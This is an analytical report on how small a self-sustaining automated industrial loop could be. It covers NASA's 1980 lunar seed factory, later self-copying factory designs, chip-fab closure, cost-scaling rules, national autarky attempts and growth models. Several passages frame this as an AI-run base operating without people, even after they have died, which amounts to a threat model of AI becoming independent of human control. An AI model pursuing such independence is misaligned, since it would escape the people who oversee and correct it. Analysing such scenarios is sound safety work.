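A working part is far more useful than the metal in it. Suppose a base finds 100 broken servers, each made of five different parts, one of which is faulty. If the faults are spread evenly, there are 80 good parts of each kind, enough for 80 working servers. If the same part is faulty in every server, the base can't assemble any. Salvage therefore works best when machines fail in different ways, and worst when they all share a weak point. On the Delta supercomputer, the part of the GPU hardware most prone to errors was a small control processor built into the chip, where no robot could replace it.

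Older parts can also be reassigned to less demanding tasks. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) examines the industry's hope that chips will move from training models to running them, and then to general bulk computing. For a company, this depends on finding enough buyers, but a base running without people could reassign its chips without needing any.

Using existing equipment makes the starting base much smaller. It could begin with some servers, solar panels, robots and a workshop, and take motors, bearings and controllers from the equipment around it. It could also inherit whole factories. A fab that people left in good order would save years of building, although it would soon need fresh chemicals and chamber parts, and its new operators would have to know how to run it.

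Inherited accelerators can last for decades if the base runs few of them at a time, but this only delays the need for new ones. Before the last usable ones fail, the base must be making its own chips, with all the mines, chemical plants and toolmakers that requires.

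## Complete factory designs and what they left out

Several engineers have tried to design a single factory that contains the mines, chemical plants and toolmakers it needs to copy itself. Most chose the Moon as the site, because sending finished machinery there is expensive and keeping workers alive costs even more. They wanted to cut launch costs rather than free AI from people, but their designs are still the most complete attempts to list what a closed loop would contain.

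### NASA's 100-tonne seed

In 1979 Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said in a speech that 100 tonnes of self-copying machinery on the Moon could grow in 20 years to a capacity of about nine million tonnes of aluminium a year. Freitas and Merkle recount that the leaders of NASA's 1980 summer study on automation decided to avoid the subject because it was too controversial. Frosch joined the group in its third week and insisted that someone work on it, so four participants, including Freitas, broke away to form their own team. The study lasted ten weeks and cost under $1 million. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and NASA's new leaders did not fund a follow-up.

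The team described two designs. In one, by Georg von Tiesenhausen and a colleague, a large factory makes parts and stores them in depots, and mobile robots assemble the parts into complete new factories next door. Each factory builds three copies and then switches to making products, so there are 40 factories after three generations (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). NASA thought one factory might need gigawatts of power.

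Freitas's design starts much smaller, with a 100-tonne seed that unfolds into a disc 120 metres across and grows outwards. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and later refill it with waste so that the factory can spread over it. The chemical section sorts the soil's minerals with an electric field and extracts metals with hydrofluoric acid. In the fabrication section, furnaces cast parts from aluminium, magnesium, iron and basalt, and lasers trim those that must fit closely. Assembly robots turn the parts into machines, which replace broken ones or extend the edge of the disc. A half-buried computer at the centre controls everything, under a canopy of solar cells.

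| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 | – |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15–76 | 380–11,000 |
| Fabrication | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6–7 | 56–76 |
| Computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar canopy | 22 | supplies the rest |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

NASA chose nominal values of 100 tonnes and 1.7 megawatts for the seed. Rockets and precedent influenced the choice of 100 tonnes as much as engineering did. It was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and Frosch had already used the number in public. It was also within the range of earlier estimates, which ran from 15 to 107 tonnes for factories that copied only part of themselves up to 433 tonnes for a self-copying interstellar probe. The one firm engineering reason was that some equipment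 was already close to its smallest practical size. An acid plant, for example, has to weigh about a tonne, and the seed has two of 1.25 tonnes each.

The team also assumed copying would take a year, then estimated how big each section had to be to make 100 tonnes of parts in that time. The sections came to between 63 and 146 tonnes, so the design is at least consistent with its own assumptions. NASA called the figures crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

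### Two growth curves

Each "working year" in NASA's growth table lasts two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would be idle during the Moon's two-week nights. Setting up the seed takes the first working year.

| Calendar years | Factories, ordinary curve | Factories, fast curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 16 | 83 |
| 20 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 36 | 131,072 | 37 million |

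On the ordinary curve each factory spends a working year building one copy, so the number doubles. On the fast curve all the factories cooperate on the next copy, so N factories finish it in 1/N of a year. Reaching N factories then takes

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

working years. For large N this is about ln N + 0.58, so the number of factories grows 2.7-fold each working year instead of twofold. NASA's claim that output could reach a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years" relies on the fast curve and on working years. In calendar time it would take 20 years, and on the ordinary curve output would then be only 51,200 tonnes.

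The fast curve is optimistic because it assumes that every new machine starts work as soon as it is finished. A thousand factories would have to complete another in about nine hours, including casting, cooling, assembly and testing. If each machine instead took half a working year to install and test, the growth rate g would satisfy g = e^(−g/2), which gives about 0.70 instead of 1. The number of machines would then double in almost exactly one working year, as on the ordinary curve. With a full year's delay, which is how long the seed takes to unpack, doubling would take 1.2 working years. Neither curve subtracts machines that wear out.

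NASA proposed to test the idea in four phases. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would have to do the same. The robot would next assemble other products, then make its parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from soil and ore. Von Tiesenhausen's report, *Self-replicating systems*, included a 20-year programme of development and demonstration. In 2003 a team at Johns Hopkins University came close to the first phase with a small robot that could join a few ready-made modules into a copy of itself. Nobody is known to have completed the third phase, in which the robot makes its parts from bars and sheets.

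### Machines made from desert soil

Klaus Lackner, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Christopher Wendt, a particle physicist at the University of Wisconsin, designed a self-copying system for Earth. Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself* traces the idea to a 1992 conversation about why scientists no longer proposed huge projects. In the version they published in 1995, robots 10 to 30 centimetres long run along electrified ceramic tracks in the desert. Some scrape up soil and carry it to furnaces, and others shape the furnaces' output into more robots, tracks and solar panels.

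The furnaces use a cycle of reactions that regenerates its own chemicals. Hot silicon removes the oxygen from the oxides of iron, magnesium, sodium and potassium, leaving the metals and quartz. Carbon removes the oxygen from the quartz, which recovers the silicon and produces carbon monoxide. Hydrogen converts the carbon monoxide to carbon and water, and an electric current splits the water to recover the hydrogen. Carbon also frees aluminium from its oxide. After a first charge of silicon and carbon, the colony needs no other chemicals, not even the fluoride that aluminium smelters use.

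The drawback is that the reactions need temperatures of up to 2,300 °C. Freitas and Merkle note that hydrogen would leak easily from such hot equipment and could explode in air, and that other studies preferred to use acid at lower temperatures. But industry has tried several of the reactions. Reynolds Metals built a pilot plant that used carbon to make aluminium, but it cost too much to run.

Lackner and Wendt expected the colony to double every three to six months. To double in six, it would have to generate the energy used to make its panels, tracks, furnaces and robots in under nine months, even if all its power went into growth. To double in three, it would have to do so in little more than four months, which is about how long a modern panel in a sunny place takes to generate the energy used to make the panel alone. Six months is therefore conceivable, but three would need much better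 panels. Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years. If it doubled every six months, it would cover only about 5,600 square kilometres by then, and would need about 16 years to cover North America.

Bass also suggests that a system with plenty of energy could get scarce metals simply by processing more soil. That is reasonable for iron, but Skinner estimated that copper takes far more energy to extract from ordinary rock than from even poor ore. Lackner and Wendt avoided the problem by using common elements for most of the system, but they did not show that robots could be made of only those elements, and they drew no blueprints for the robots. They left so much undecided that their cost estimate ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

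### Starting with crude machines

*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) starts with machines that cannot copy themselves. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It makes four kilograms of parts an hour. Because the refinery produces only poor alloys, the second generation of machines is cruder than the first and 2.5 times as heavy. Later generations make better materials and so better machines, quickly repeating industrial history from the 1700s onwards. Operators on Earth control the robots at first, with a delay of about 2.5 seconds, and the robots gradually become autonomous.

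The smaller version lands 12 tonnes over about 20 years and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. The larger one lands 41 tonnes and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. Both results depend heavily on printing speed. The model assumes half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers at the time produced only 0.10 to 0.15. At that rate, each generation could take up to ten years. Sunlight matters almost as much. If there is enough for the machines to work 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, growth falls more than tenfold.

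The plan reaches full closure in the sixth generation. The third generation makes circuit boards but imports the chips, the fourth builds lithography machines, and the fifth makes its own chips, with fewer transistors than those from Earth. Lithography machines are extremely difficult to build on Earth, as China's attempts show, but Metzger and colleagues expected that within a couple of decades robots would build them on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth.

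### Motors without copper

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has concentrated on the two components that every robot needs, motors and electronics. *Are self-replicating machines feasible* identifies nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical issue, so the motors have to be made from lunar materials. Ellery would replace rare-earth magnets with electromagnets with silicon-steel cores, and would make the windings from nickel or an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt instead of copper. Nickel conducts electricity only about a quarter as well as copper, so these motors would be larger or run hotter. By 2017 Ellery's group had printed motor cores from plastic filled with iron particles and had made a flat motor with a printed frame and coils, but people still assembled the motors by hand.

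In a talk at NASA, Ellery calculated that if each 10-tonne factory built two copies of itself every six months, there could be nearly 1.6 million factories after six and a half years. Per tonne of factory, that is eight times NASA's rate of production. None of the motor experiments provides evidence for or against that rate.

The lunar surface does not supply everything Ellery's scheme needs. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) concludes that material from asteroids would give the scheme full physical closure. It also proposes nuclear power, which would work through the lunar night but would require the system to copy reactors and their fuel as well. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* instead simplifies the machines, using mechanical controls and manufacturing methods from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

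### SpaceX's lunar factories

Companies have begun to make similar plans. In February 2026 Elon Musk wrote that his rocket company, SpaceX, was now working towards "a self-growing city on the moon", possibly in less than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). eWeek's *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon* (2026) reports that he told investors in August that robots would build automated factories there.

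Fortune's *Pure insanity* (2026) describes the plan in SpaceX's regulatory filings for factories on the Moon. They would make satellites for AI computing from aluminium, titanium and silicon in lunar soil, and an electromagnetic launcher would throw the satellites into space. Lunar material could make up almost all of a satellite's mass, but the chips that do all its computing would come from Earth.

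### The missing chip factory

The table compares the designs that come with growth figures.

| | NASA | Lackner and Wendt | Metzger and colleagues | Ellery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 100 tonnes | A colony the size of a football field | 7.7 tonnes, rising to 12–41 as more arrives | 10 tonnes |
| Later size | 51,200 tonnes after 20 years (ordinary curve) | A million square kilometres or more | 156–40,000 tonnes | 16 million tonnes after 6.5 years |
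| Closure claimed | Full in principle, 90–95% as a cheaper option | Full, but shown only for the process chemicals | Partial at first, full by the sixth generation | Nearly full |
| Copying time | Two calendar years | 3–6 months | About two years per generation | Six months for two copies |
| Imports | None, or 5–10% | First charge of silicon and carbon | Early robots and electronics, chips until the fifth generation | Little after the first factory |
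| Built and tested | None of the factory | Some of the reactions, by industry | Excavators and oxygen plants, on Earth | Parts of motors, a simple rover controller |

Electronics are the weakest part of all four designs. NASA's table lists three tonnes of equipment for making them, but in brackets. The low estimate for the whole fabrication section is only 137 kilograms, so the 63-tonne total must leave that equipment out. Lackner and Wendt did not specify a chip plant. In Metzger's first set of machines, the itemised electronics weigh about 390 kilograms, or 5 per cent of the total, and all of them come from Earth. Ellery would use vacuum tubes. Even the 50-kilogram Autofac in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, which is meant for Earth, needs electronics delivered.

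The omission makes sense for a lunar factory that can import its chips. The designers also expected the factories to need little computing. NASA's seed has 34 gigabytes of memory, about a twentieth of the size of DeepSeek-V3's parameters. Lackner and Wendt preferred simple robots that react to whatever is near them, with people occasionally fixing faults. A base without people would need an AI that could find the faults itself.

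Such a base could probably power that AI. Twenty brain-sized AIs on 90-nanometre chips would use about 220 kilowatts, an eighth of the NASA seed's supply. Replacing the chips would be far harder. Three tonnes of equipment was less unreasonable for 1980 chips, whose features were several micrometres wide. Japan's Minimal Fab shows how small the machines for such chips can be. But a single lithography machine for 90-nanometre chips weighs several tonnes, and a fab also needs many other kinds of tools. One of ASML's EUV machines weighs about 150 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed. None of the designs includes a fab that could make chips for modern AI.

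### From the Moon to Earth

Much of the rest would be easier on Earth. Chemical processing is potentially the heaviest part of NASA's seed and uses most of its power, because the factory has to get every element from ordinary soil. A factory on Earth could use ore or scrap. Today's copper ore is more than 300 times as rich in copper as lunar soil. Plastics, lubricants, rubber seals and photoresists need carbon, which makes up only about 100 parts per million of lunar soil. A lunar factory would have to process more than ten tonnes of soil to get a kilogram of carbon. Metzger and colleagues plan to get it from ice near the Moon's poles, but on Earth it is available from coal, plants and the air.

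On Earth, rocket capacity would not limit the size of the seed factory. A large cargo ship can carry a thousand times the mass of NASA's factory, so a designer would not have to leave out a chip fab to save weight. Nights are also much shorter than on the Moon.

The Moon has some advantages over Earth. Its natural vacuum suits solar-cell coating and electron beams, which need pumps and sealed chambers on Earth. Machines there don't rust, and low gravity lets designers use weaker metals. A factory on Earth would need protection from rain, and Lackner and Wendt had to plan for storms that wash away the tracks. Earth's air and water would supply most of a fab's gases and its rinsing water, but the fab would still need the same optics, photoresists and process knowledge as one on the Moon.

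## How small the loop could be

The lunar factories look small partly because they leave out the chip plant. Writers who start from existing industry get much larger answers. In 2010 the science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that maintaining present technology without improving it would take between 100 million and one billion people, as quoted in *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). The upper figure covers North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, reaches about 600 million by adding 400 million Americans, 100 million people abroad who make goods for them, and 100 million more who supply those workers.

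| Estimate | Size | What it counts as closed |
|---|---|---|
| The Autofac workshop | 50 kilograms | Metal parts only, with electronics and the AI's data centre outside |
| The lunar seed of NASA's study | 100 tonnes | Everything in principle, but without a finished design for a chip plant |
| Freitas's self-copying interstellar probe | 433 tonnes | Everything in principle |
| Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry | 156 to 40,000 tonnes | Everything by the sixth generation, including simple chips |
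| Lee's society run by AI | Tens of millions of workers | Everything, with people doing what robots can't |
| Stross's technological society | 100 million to one billion people | Everything, including what the people themselves consume |
| Carl Feynman's starting point for the Autofac | The whole economy | Everything |

These figures can't be averaged, because the machines are light only when their designers leave something outside the loop or unfinished, and the populations are large because they include many people who feed, teach, heal and house one another. Suppose that half of Stross's 100 million people work, that a quarter of those workers make or maintain things the loop needs, and that one robot working round the clock replaces four people. The loop would then need about three million robots. The quarter is a guess, and if the share were a tenth, the loop would need 1.25 million.

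Lee's figure is also very rough. Later in the conversation with Cotra, Lee is unsure whether the total is in the millions or the hundreds of millions. Lee was also thinking of a modern civilisation with its full range of products, which is much more than a base that only maintains its own computers.

NASA's team had no figure for the minimum either. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the study, says the minimum "remains unknown". *Realization*, the part that sets out a research programme, adds only that the designs studied so far were quite large. Nobody is known to have produced a figure since then based on a complete parts list.

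### What an economy without customers could drop

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Feynman starts from the claim that nothing smaller than the entire economy can reproduce itself. A reader replied that the same economy without pianos, piano makers or piano teachers could still reproduce itself, so the whole economy can't be the minimum. Another reader pointed out that a national economy may be too small, since the United States depends on "Vitamin Xi" and "Vitamin T[aiwan]".

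The piano argument also applies to other luxuries and most duplicate models. The same reader suggested five types of car instead of a thousand, and five colours of paint. Without people, the base could also drop food, housing and medicine. But the argument is only reliable for goods that no factory needs. The base could manage with one colour of paint, but its steel would rust without any paint or other coating.

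The next step is to accept worse materials and methods. A base might use a handful of alloys and a few sizes of screw, and make most parts on general-purpose machines. The reader said this reduces the engineering work needed to design the base. Using fewer sizes of screw may not reduce the number of machines, since a machine that can cut four sizes can usually cut forty. Using less rubber and plastic also reduces the base's dependence on rubber trees and oil wells.

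Standard parts also reduce the number of spares needed. Suppose a base has 100 kinds of bearing, and one bearing of each kind fails per year on average. To be more than 99 per cent sure of having enough of any one kind for a year, it needs four spares of each, or 400 in all. If all the bearings are the same kind, about 130 spares give the same assurance, because above-average failures in some machines are usually offset by below-average failures in others.

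### Do rare skills need a large population?

Stross's argument for a large minimum population is mainly about training. A trade with only 500 practitioners has to train about 20 new ones a year, plus extra to cover dropouts, and it also needs teachers. Civil aviation alone might take half a million people. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reproduces more of the post, including his argument that products have become harder to simplify. The crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could maintain it with the tools and skills on board, but nobody can do that with an airliner. Even a space suit takes hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people to design and build. Stross concluded that a Mars colony could be independent only if it began with 100 million people.

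Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, connected this to a theory from anthropology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and the few thousand people there seem to have stopped making some of their more complicated tools. In the model that anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson describe, learners copy the most skilled person they know. Most do slightly worse, but a few get lucky and do better. A large population has enough lucky learners to maintain its skills, while a small population's skills gradually decline. Farrell noted that the theory seemed to rest more on modelling than on direct evidence.

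Both arguments are much weaker for AI. A trained model can be copied exactly, so a trade that now needs 500 people needs only one stored model and enough robots to do the work. It needs no new trainees each year, and its skills don't fade when few machines use them. The model still has to learn the trade first, and tacit knowledge makes that a problem in the chip industry.

A small base would also gain experience more slowly. If a type of pump develops a certain fault once in every 1,000 years of operation, the fault will occur about ten times a year in an industry with 10,000 pumps, which will soon learn how to fix it. In a base with ten pumps, it will occur about once a century. There are many such faults, so the base would still encounter some, and each would probably be new to it. Inherited repair records would help as long as the base used the same kind of pump, but simplifying the design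 would make them less useful.

Scattered deposits are another reason to expect a large loop. Robots can stay at a remote mine more easily than people can, but each site needs power, spare parts, transport and enough robots to repair one another. If a base had 30 such sites and needed at least 20 robots at each, it would need at least 600 robots in the field, however little it mined. A base with 10,000 robots could spare that many, but a base with 1,000 would have at most 400 left for everything else. A small base could instead visit each deposit once, collect decades of supply and leave.

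### The six-tenths rule

Small plants usually cost more for each tonne they make. Chemical Engineering's *Why Big Always Wins* explains part of the reason with vessels such as tanks and reactors, most of which begin as flat sheets. If a tank becomes twice as long, wide and high, it holds eight times as much but needs only four times as much sheet. The cost of the sheet therefore rises as capacity to the power of two-thirds. For whole plants, engineers often use a power of about 0.6:

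new cost = old cost × (new capacity / old capacity)^0.6

A plant with a tenth of the capacity costs about a quarter as much (0.1^0.6 ≈ 0.25), so it costs 2.5 times as much per tonne of output.

Suppose that an industrial base the size of the American economy can make the equivalent of all its own equipment in one year. A base with a thousandth of the output would need 0.001^0.6, or 1.6 per cent, of the equipment. It would make only 0.1 per cent as much each year, so it would take about 16 years to copy its own equipment. Factory machinery often lasts about that long, so the small base would use all its output to replace worn-out equipment and would never grow.

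This base would produce as much as an American city of 340,000 people but have as much equipment as a state of more than five million. Binder's figures put American equipment, buildings and public works at about $34 trillion, so the base's 1.6 per cent would be worth $540 billion. If the base had only a thousandth of the American total, or $34 billion worth, then under the rule it would produce a hundred-thousandth of American output and need a century to copy itself.

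The result depends heavily on the exponent. The last column shows the smallest output at which a base could replace its equipment every 16 years.

| Exponent | Copying time at a thousandth of American output | Smallest base that could replace itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 years | 1/256 of American output |
| 0.6 | 16 years | About 1/1,000 |
| 0.7 | 8 years | About 1/10,000 |
| 0.8 | 4 years | About 1/1,000,000 |
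| 1.0 | 1 year | No minimum |

Raising the exponent from 0.6 to 0.7 shrinks the smallest possible base tenfold, and nobody knows the right exponent for a whole economy to that accuracy. It varies widely even within a chemical plant. Process Engineering's *Cost/Capacity Relationships from first principles* (2000) lists exponents of 0.3 for storage tanks, 0.52 for centrifugal pumps, 0.85 for furnaces and 1.2 for some rock crushers. An exponent above 1 means that small machines cost less per unit of capacity than large ones. For an example plant with columns, heat exchangers, pumps and tanks, the average is 0.64.

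That average works for modest changes in size but underestimates the cost of large ones. With an exponent of 0.64, a plant a thousandth the size would cost 12 times as much per tonne. Applying each item's own exponent gives 29 times as much, largely because the cost of the storage tanks falls so slowly with size that their share of the total rises from 16 per cent to about two-thirds.

### Where the rule fails

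Applying the rule across a factor of a thousand is already doubtful. Weber and Snowden-Swan used an exponent of about 0.6 in *The economics of numbering up a chemical process enterprise* to estimate the cost of a very small plant that turns sewage sludge into oil. They called the result highly uncertain, partly because they had scaled the equipment down so far. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare similarly warns that the exact formula may not hold for the tiny nuclear reactors that companies now propose, although geometry still puts small reactors at a disadvantage.

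The illustration also treats the American economy as a single plant, when it has many plants of most kinds. If it had 100 identical foundries, a smaller base could keep just one and run it as efficiently as before. If every industry were like this, a base with a thousandth of the output would have to shrink its plants only tenfold, and would copy itself in about two and a half years instead of 16. The full penalty applies to industries that have only one or two plants.

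Some equipment is modular, meaning that a large installation consists of many copies of a small unit. Solar farms, aluminium smelters and machine shops are all partly modular, so smaller ones have fewer units of the same kind. *Scaling Relations in Modular Process Design* (2019) shows that the less money a technology saves by getting larger, the better it scales down. A base could therefore stay small by using processes that gain little from size, even if ordinary companies avoid them.

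Companies can also make small units cheaper by building many of them. Weber and Snowden-Swan estimated that the first of their sludge plants would cost about $166,000 per barrel of daily capacity. If costs fell by 20 per cent each time the number of plants built doubled, the 1,500th would cost about $16,000 per barrel. If they fell by 10 per cent, it would cost about $55,000. *Small Modular Infrastructure* argues that in transport, power and materials processing, such savings generally match those from building larger units. It also finds that large power stations cost less to run mainly because they need fewer workers per unit of power, an advantage that cheap automation can remove.

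These savings suit a growing base. A base that only has to keep running might build one sludge plant every 20 years and would never reach the 1,500th. It could use what earlier builders had learned, but a production line for sludge plants would take far more resources to build than it saved.

Machining may follow the opposite rule. Feynman's small workshop has 1/125 of the mass of a full-sized one and 1/25 of the output, so mass scales with output to the power of 1.5, though only for cutting and assembling metal. A loop that combined such workshops with furnaces and chemical plants would probably need the two at very different scales. In *Feasibility*, NASA's team similarly expected that its factory could shrink in proportion until one component couldn't, and that the whole factory might then need a new design.

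Inefficiency from other sources uses up the same margin. If a base can copy itself in one year at full efficiency and its equipment lasts 16 years, it can still grow as long as the total slowdown is less than sixteenfold. Suppose that small plants slow copying by a factor of 2.5, and poor materials and clumsy robots by a factor of two each, making it ten times slower overall. The base would use 62 per cent of its output to replace worn-out equipment and could still double in about 18 years. If having fewer specialised machines halved its speed again, copying would take 20 years, longer than its equipment lasts, and the base would shrink.

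Building equipment that lasts longer can widen the margin. Heavy, simple lathes can work for 50 years if their bearings are replaced. A base with such equipment could tolerate a larger slowdown, as long as replacing faster-wearing parts, such as robot joints and pump seals, took only a small share of its effort.

### Countries that tried

No country has tried to find the smallest possible industrial base, but several have tried to make more of their own technology than was economical. Their population figures are approximate.

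| Country | Population | What it made | Lag or penalty | What still came from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 16 million | A one-megabit memory chip | At least two years late, at 100 times the cost | Western equipment and know-how |
| Soviet Union | 290 million | Copies of American computers and processors | Often five years or more | Western designs and some chipmaking tools |
| North Korea | 26 million | Missiles, machine tools, fibre made from coal | Poor quality, power shortages | Oil and most electronics |
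| China | 1.4 billion | Phone chips and AI accelerators without EUV | Higher power use, lower output | Lithography tools and some advanced memory |

East Germany is the best test of the case for a small loop, because it had less than a sixth of Stross's minimum population. In 1977 the ruling party's Central Committee learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014). Over the next twelve years the state spent billions of marks on catching up. The secret police obtained banned hardware, software and know-how in the West, according to the Stasi-Mediathek archive.

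The country also built much of its own equipment. The German weekly Jungle World reports that companies in Jena and Dresden developed electron-beam writers, coating machines, ion-beam etchers and other lithography tools. The party leadership ordered a one-megabit chip in February 1986, and engineers presented working samples in September 1988. By then Toshiba had been mass-producing an equivalent for two years and was developing a four-megabit chip. The Dresden research centre made only small quantities of the East German chip, and Marotz puts its cost at about 100 times that of Toshiba's.

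Small quantities explain part of that cost. If Toshiba had made a thousand times as many chips as East Germany, or about ten more doublings, and each doubling cut costs by 20 per cent, its chips would have cost about a ninth as much. Chipmakers' costs often fall faster than this, so quantity could explain more of the difference. Low yields and central planning probably mattered too, as did the Western embargo, which forced East Germany to develop or smuggle tools it would otherwise have bought. After reunification in 1990, customers could buy cheap foreign chips, and the East German chip never reached mass production.

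A chip that costs 100 times too much could not compete as an export, but it might be acceptable in a closed loop. If chips normally took 0.2 per cent of a base's effort, a hundredfold increase would bring them to about a sixth of the new, larger total, and copying the base would take 20 per cent longer. If they normally took 1 per cent, copying would take twice as long. East Germany's programme is therefore fairly good evidence that a small industrial country can make older kinds of chip when cost hardly matters. It doesn't show that the country could have done so alone. Its chips also had features around a micrometre wide, so they would have suited motor controllers but not modern AI.

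The Soviet Union was large enough by Stross's standard and had deposits of nearly every important mineral. In the late 1960s its leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and factories across the Eastern bloc began making the copies in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet engineers later copied Intel processors as well. Copying kept them behind, and secrecy, low yields and plans that rewarded quantity over quality widened the gap. The country also bought or smuggled Western chipmaking tools. These failures came much more from policy than from size. The lag would matter little to a loop, since Soviet computers and controllers were good enough for spacecraft, power stations and steelworks.

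North Korea has taken substitution further than most countries. It has little oil, so it makes a fibre called vinalon from coal and limestone. Making vinalon takes a lot of electricity, and the fabric is stiff and hard to dye. The main factory stopped in the 1990s and reopened only in 2010. By then the country had been through an industrial collapse and a famine, after losing the cheap oil and spare parts the Soviet Union had supplied. Investigators who took apart a North Korean missile fired at Ukraine in January 2024 found about 290 foreign electronic components, although sanctions ban their sale to North Korea.

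The causes are hard to separate in North Korea's case. A country of 26 million can't support many specialised factories, but heavy military spending, sanctions and bad planning would have hurt a larger one too. South Korea has only twice as many people and runs some of the world's most advanced memory fabs, but it relies on trade and imports most of its ore, fuel and chipmaking equipment. Neither country offers much evidence that a small population could make everything at once, though both relied on human specialists, who take decades to train.

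China has a large population and plenty of money, but by most estimates it makes well under half of the chips it uses. A 2015 plan set a target of about 70 per cent by 2025. Between 2014 and 2024 the state set up three national chip funds with a combined capital of nearly 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion), and local and private spending was much larger. In 2024 China imported about $385 billion worth of chips, though many left the country again inside phones and computers.

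For years Chinese fabs had little reason to buy local tools when they could get better ones from ASML or Japan. American export controls have since given them a strong reason, and local suppliers have grown quickly. But SMIC still relies on imported lithography machines, and Huawei on some foreign memory. China has these gaps despite its size because it is trying to catch up with a moving frontier, in an industry where other countries had decades of practice.

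A loop could use a much older generation of chips. The earlier estimates suggest that 90-nanometre chips might be good enough to run AI, and a state-owned company in Shanghai has offered a lithography machine for that generation for years. A fab that made these chips with only Chinese tools, gases, resists and spare parts would be a better test of closure than another attempt to make frontier chips. No company has publicly shown such a fab. It would also still rely on the rest of Chinese industry, so it would show that a loop can close at that level but not how small the loop can be.

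## How long it would take to close the loop

Companies would probably automate one plant at a time and keep buying whatever their machines could not yet make, so nobody would have to build the smallest possible base from nothing. The loop would close inside the human economy once the automated plants no longer bought anything that took human labour to make.

An automated sector can become more dependent on human-run plants even as the share of its equipment that comes from them falls. Suppose the sector doubles in size every year and that share halves every two years. After eight years the share has fallen from 40 to 2.5 per cent, but the sector is 256 times larger, so it buys 16 times as much from those plants as it did at the start. The date of closure therefore depends on how fast the sector grows and on how fast it learns to make the last few products, and the second of these is much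 harder for economists to model.

### Growing with outside help

Binder's simplest model has a human economy that produces Y a year and invests a share s of it in the automated sector. That sector reinvests all its own output, so by itself it would grow at the von Neumann growth rate, g. If it starts with no equipment, its stock after t years is:

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

The American economy has equipment and buildings worth about 1.7 times its yearly output. The automated sector therefore matches the human economy when K reaches 1.7Y, which takes ln(1 + 1.7g/s)/g years:

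| Share of GDP invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.8 years | 11.5 years | 6.4 years |
| 1% | 13.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 5% | 8.1 years | 5.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 13% | 5.3 years | 3.6 years | 2.3 years |

The United States now puts about 13 per cent of GDP into physical capital, including housing, so the investment in the last row would use all of it. Raising investment fiftyfold, from 0.1 to 5 per cent, cuts the time by only about half, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own output.

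Closing the loop might take far less equipment than matching the whole economy. In the earlier example, a base with a thousandth of American output needed $540 billion of equipment, or about 1.8 per cent of GDP. With 1 per cent of GDP a year and g at 0.6, the sector would have that much in about 15 months, so money would not be the main obstacle. But a sector this small can grow at 0.6 only while somebody sells it the parts it can't make. On its own, the base would use all its output to replace worn-out equipment.

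Binder's more detailed model divides the economy into 71 sectors and keeps people's consumption at today's level. A planner decides which sectors to expand. The best plan is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, whatever the planner ultimately wants to make (economists call this the turnpike theorem). Machinery and metals double within months because their present output is small compared with what rapid growth needs. Utilities, which include electricity, take longest because they are already large and need a lot of equipment to expand:

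| Assumptions | Utilities double | Reach four times | Reach eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at central cost | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same, with plants running round the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These times are close to those from the simple formula at g = 0.6, although the formula measures total output instead of energy. If people consume half of all output and new equipment takes six months to start work, the first doubling in the last row takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Binder's summary in August was similar, with electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two.

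Demolishing existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and much of the rest is housing. Salvage would matter much more if the base were still running after the people around it had died.

### Waiting for factories

Equipment produces nothing while it is under construction. If an economy would grow at a rate a without delays, and new equipment takes L years to start work, its actual growth rate satisfies:

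g = a × e^(−gL)

The faster the economy grows, the more a given delay costs, because the economy has outgrown each factory by the time it opens.

| Doubling time without delays | With a half-year delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 5.2 months | 8.5 months | 15 months |
| 2.6 months | 5.5 months | 11 months |

A half-year delay adds about a third to the doubling time in the first row and more than doubles it in the last. When growth is as fast as in the last row, shortening construction can reduce the doubling time more than making the machines more productive.

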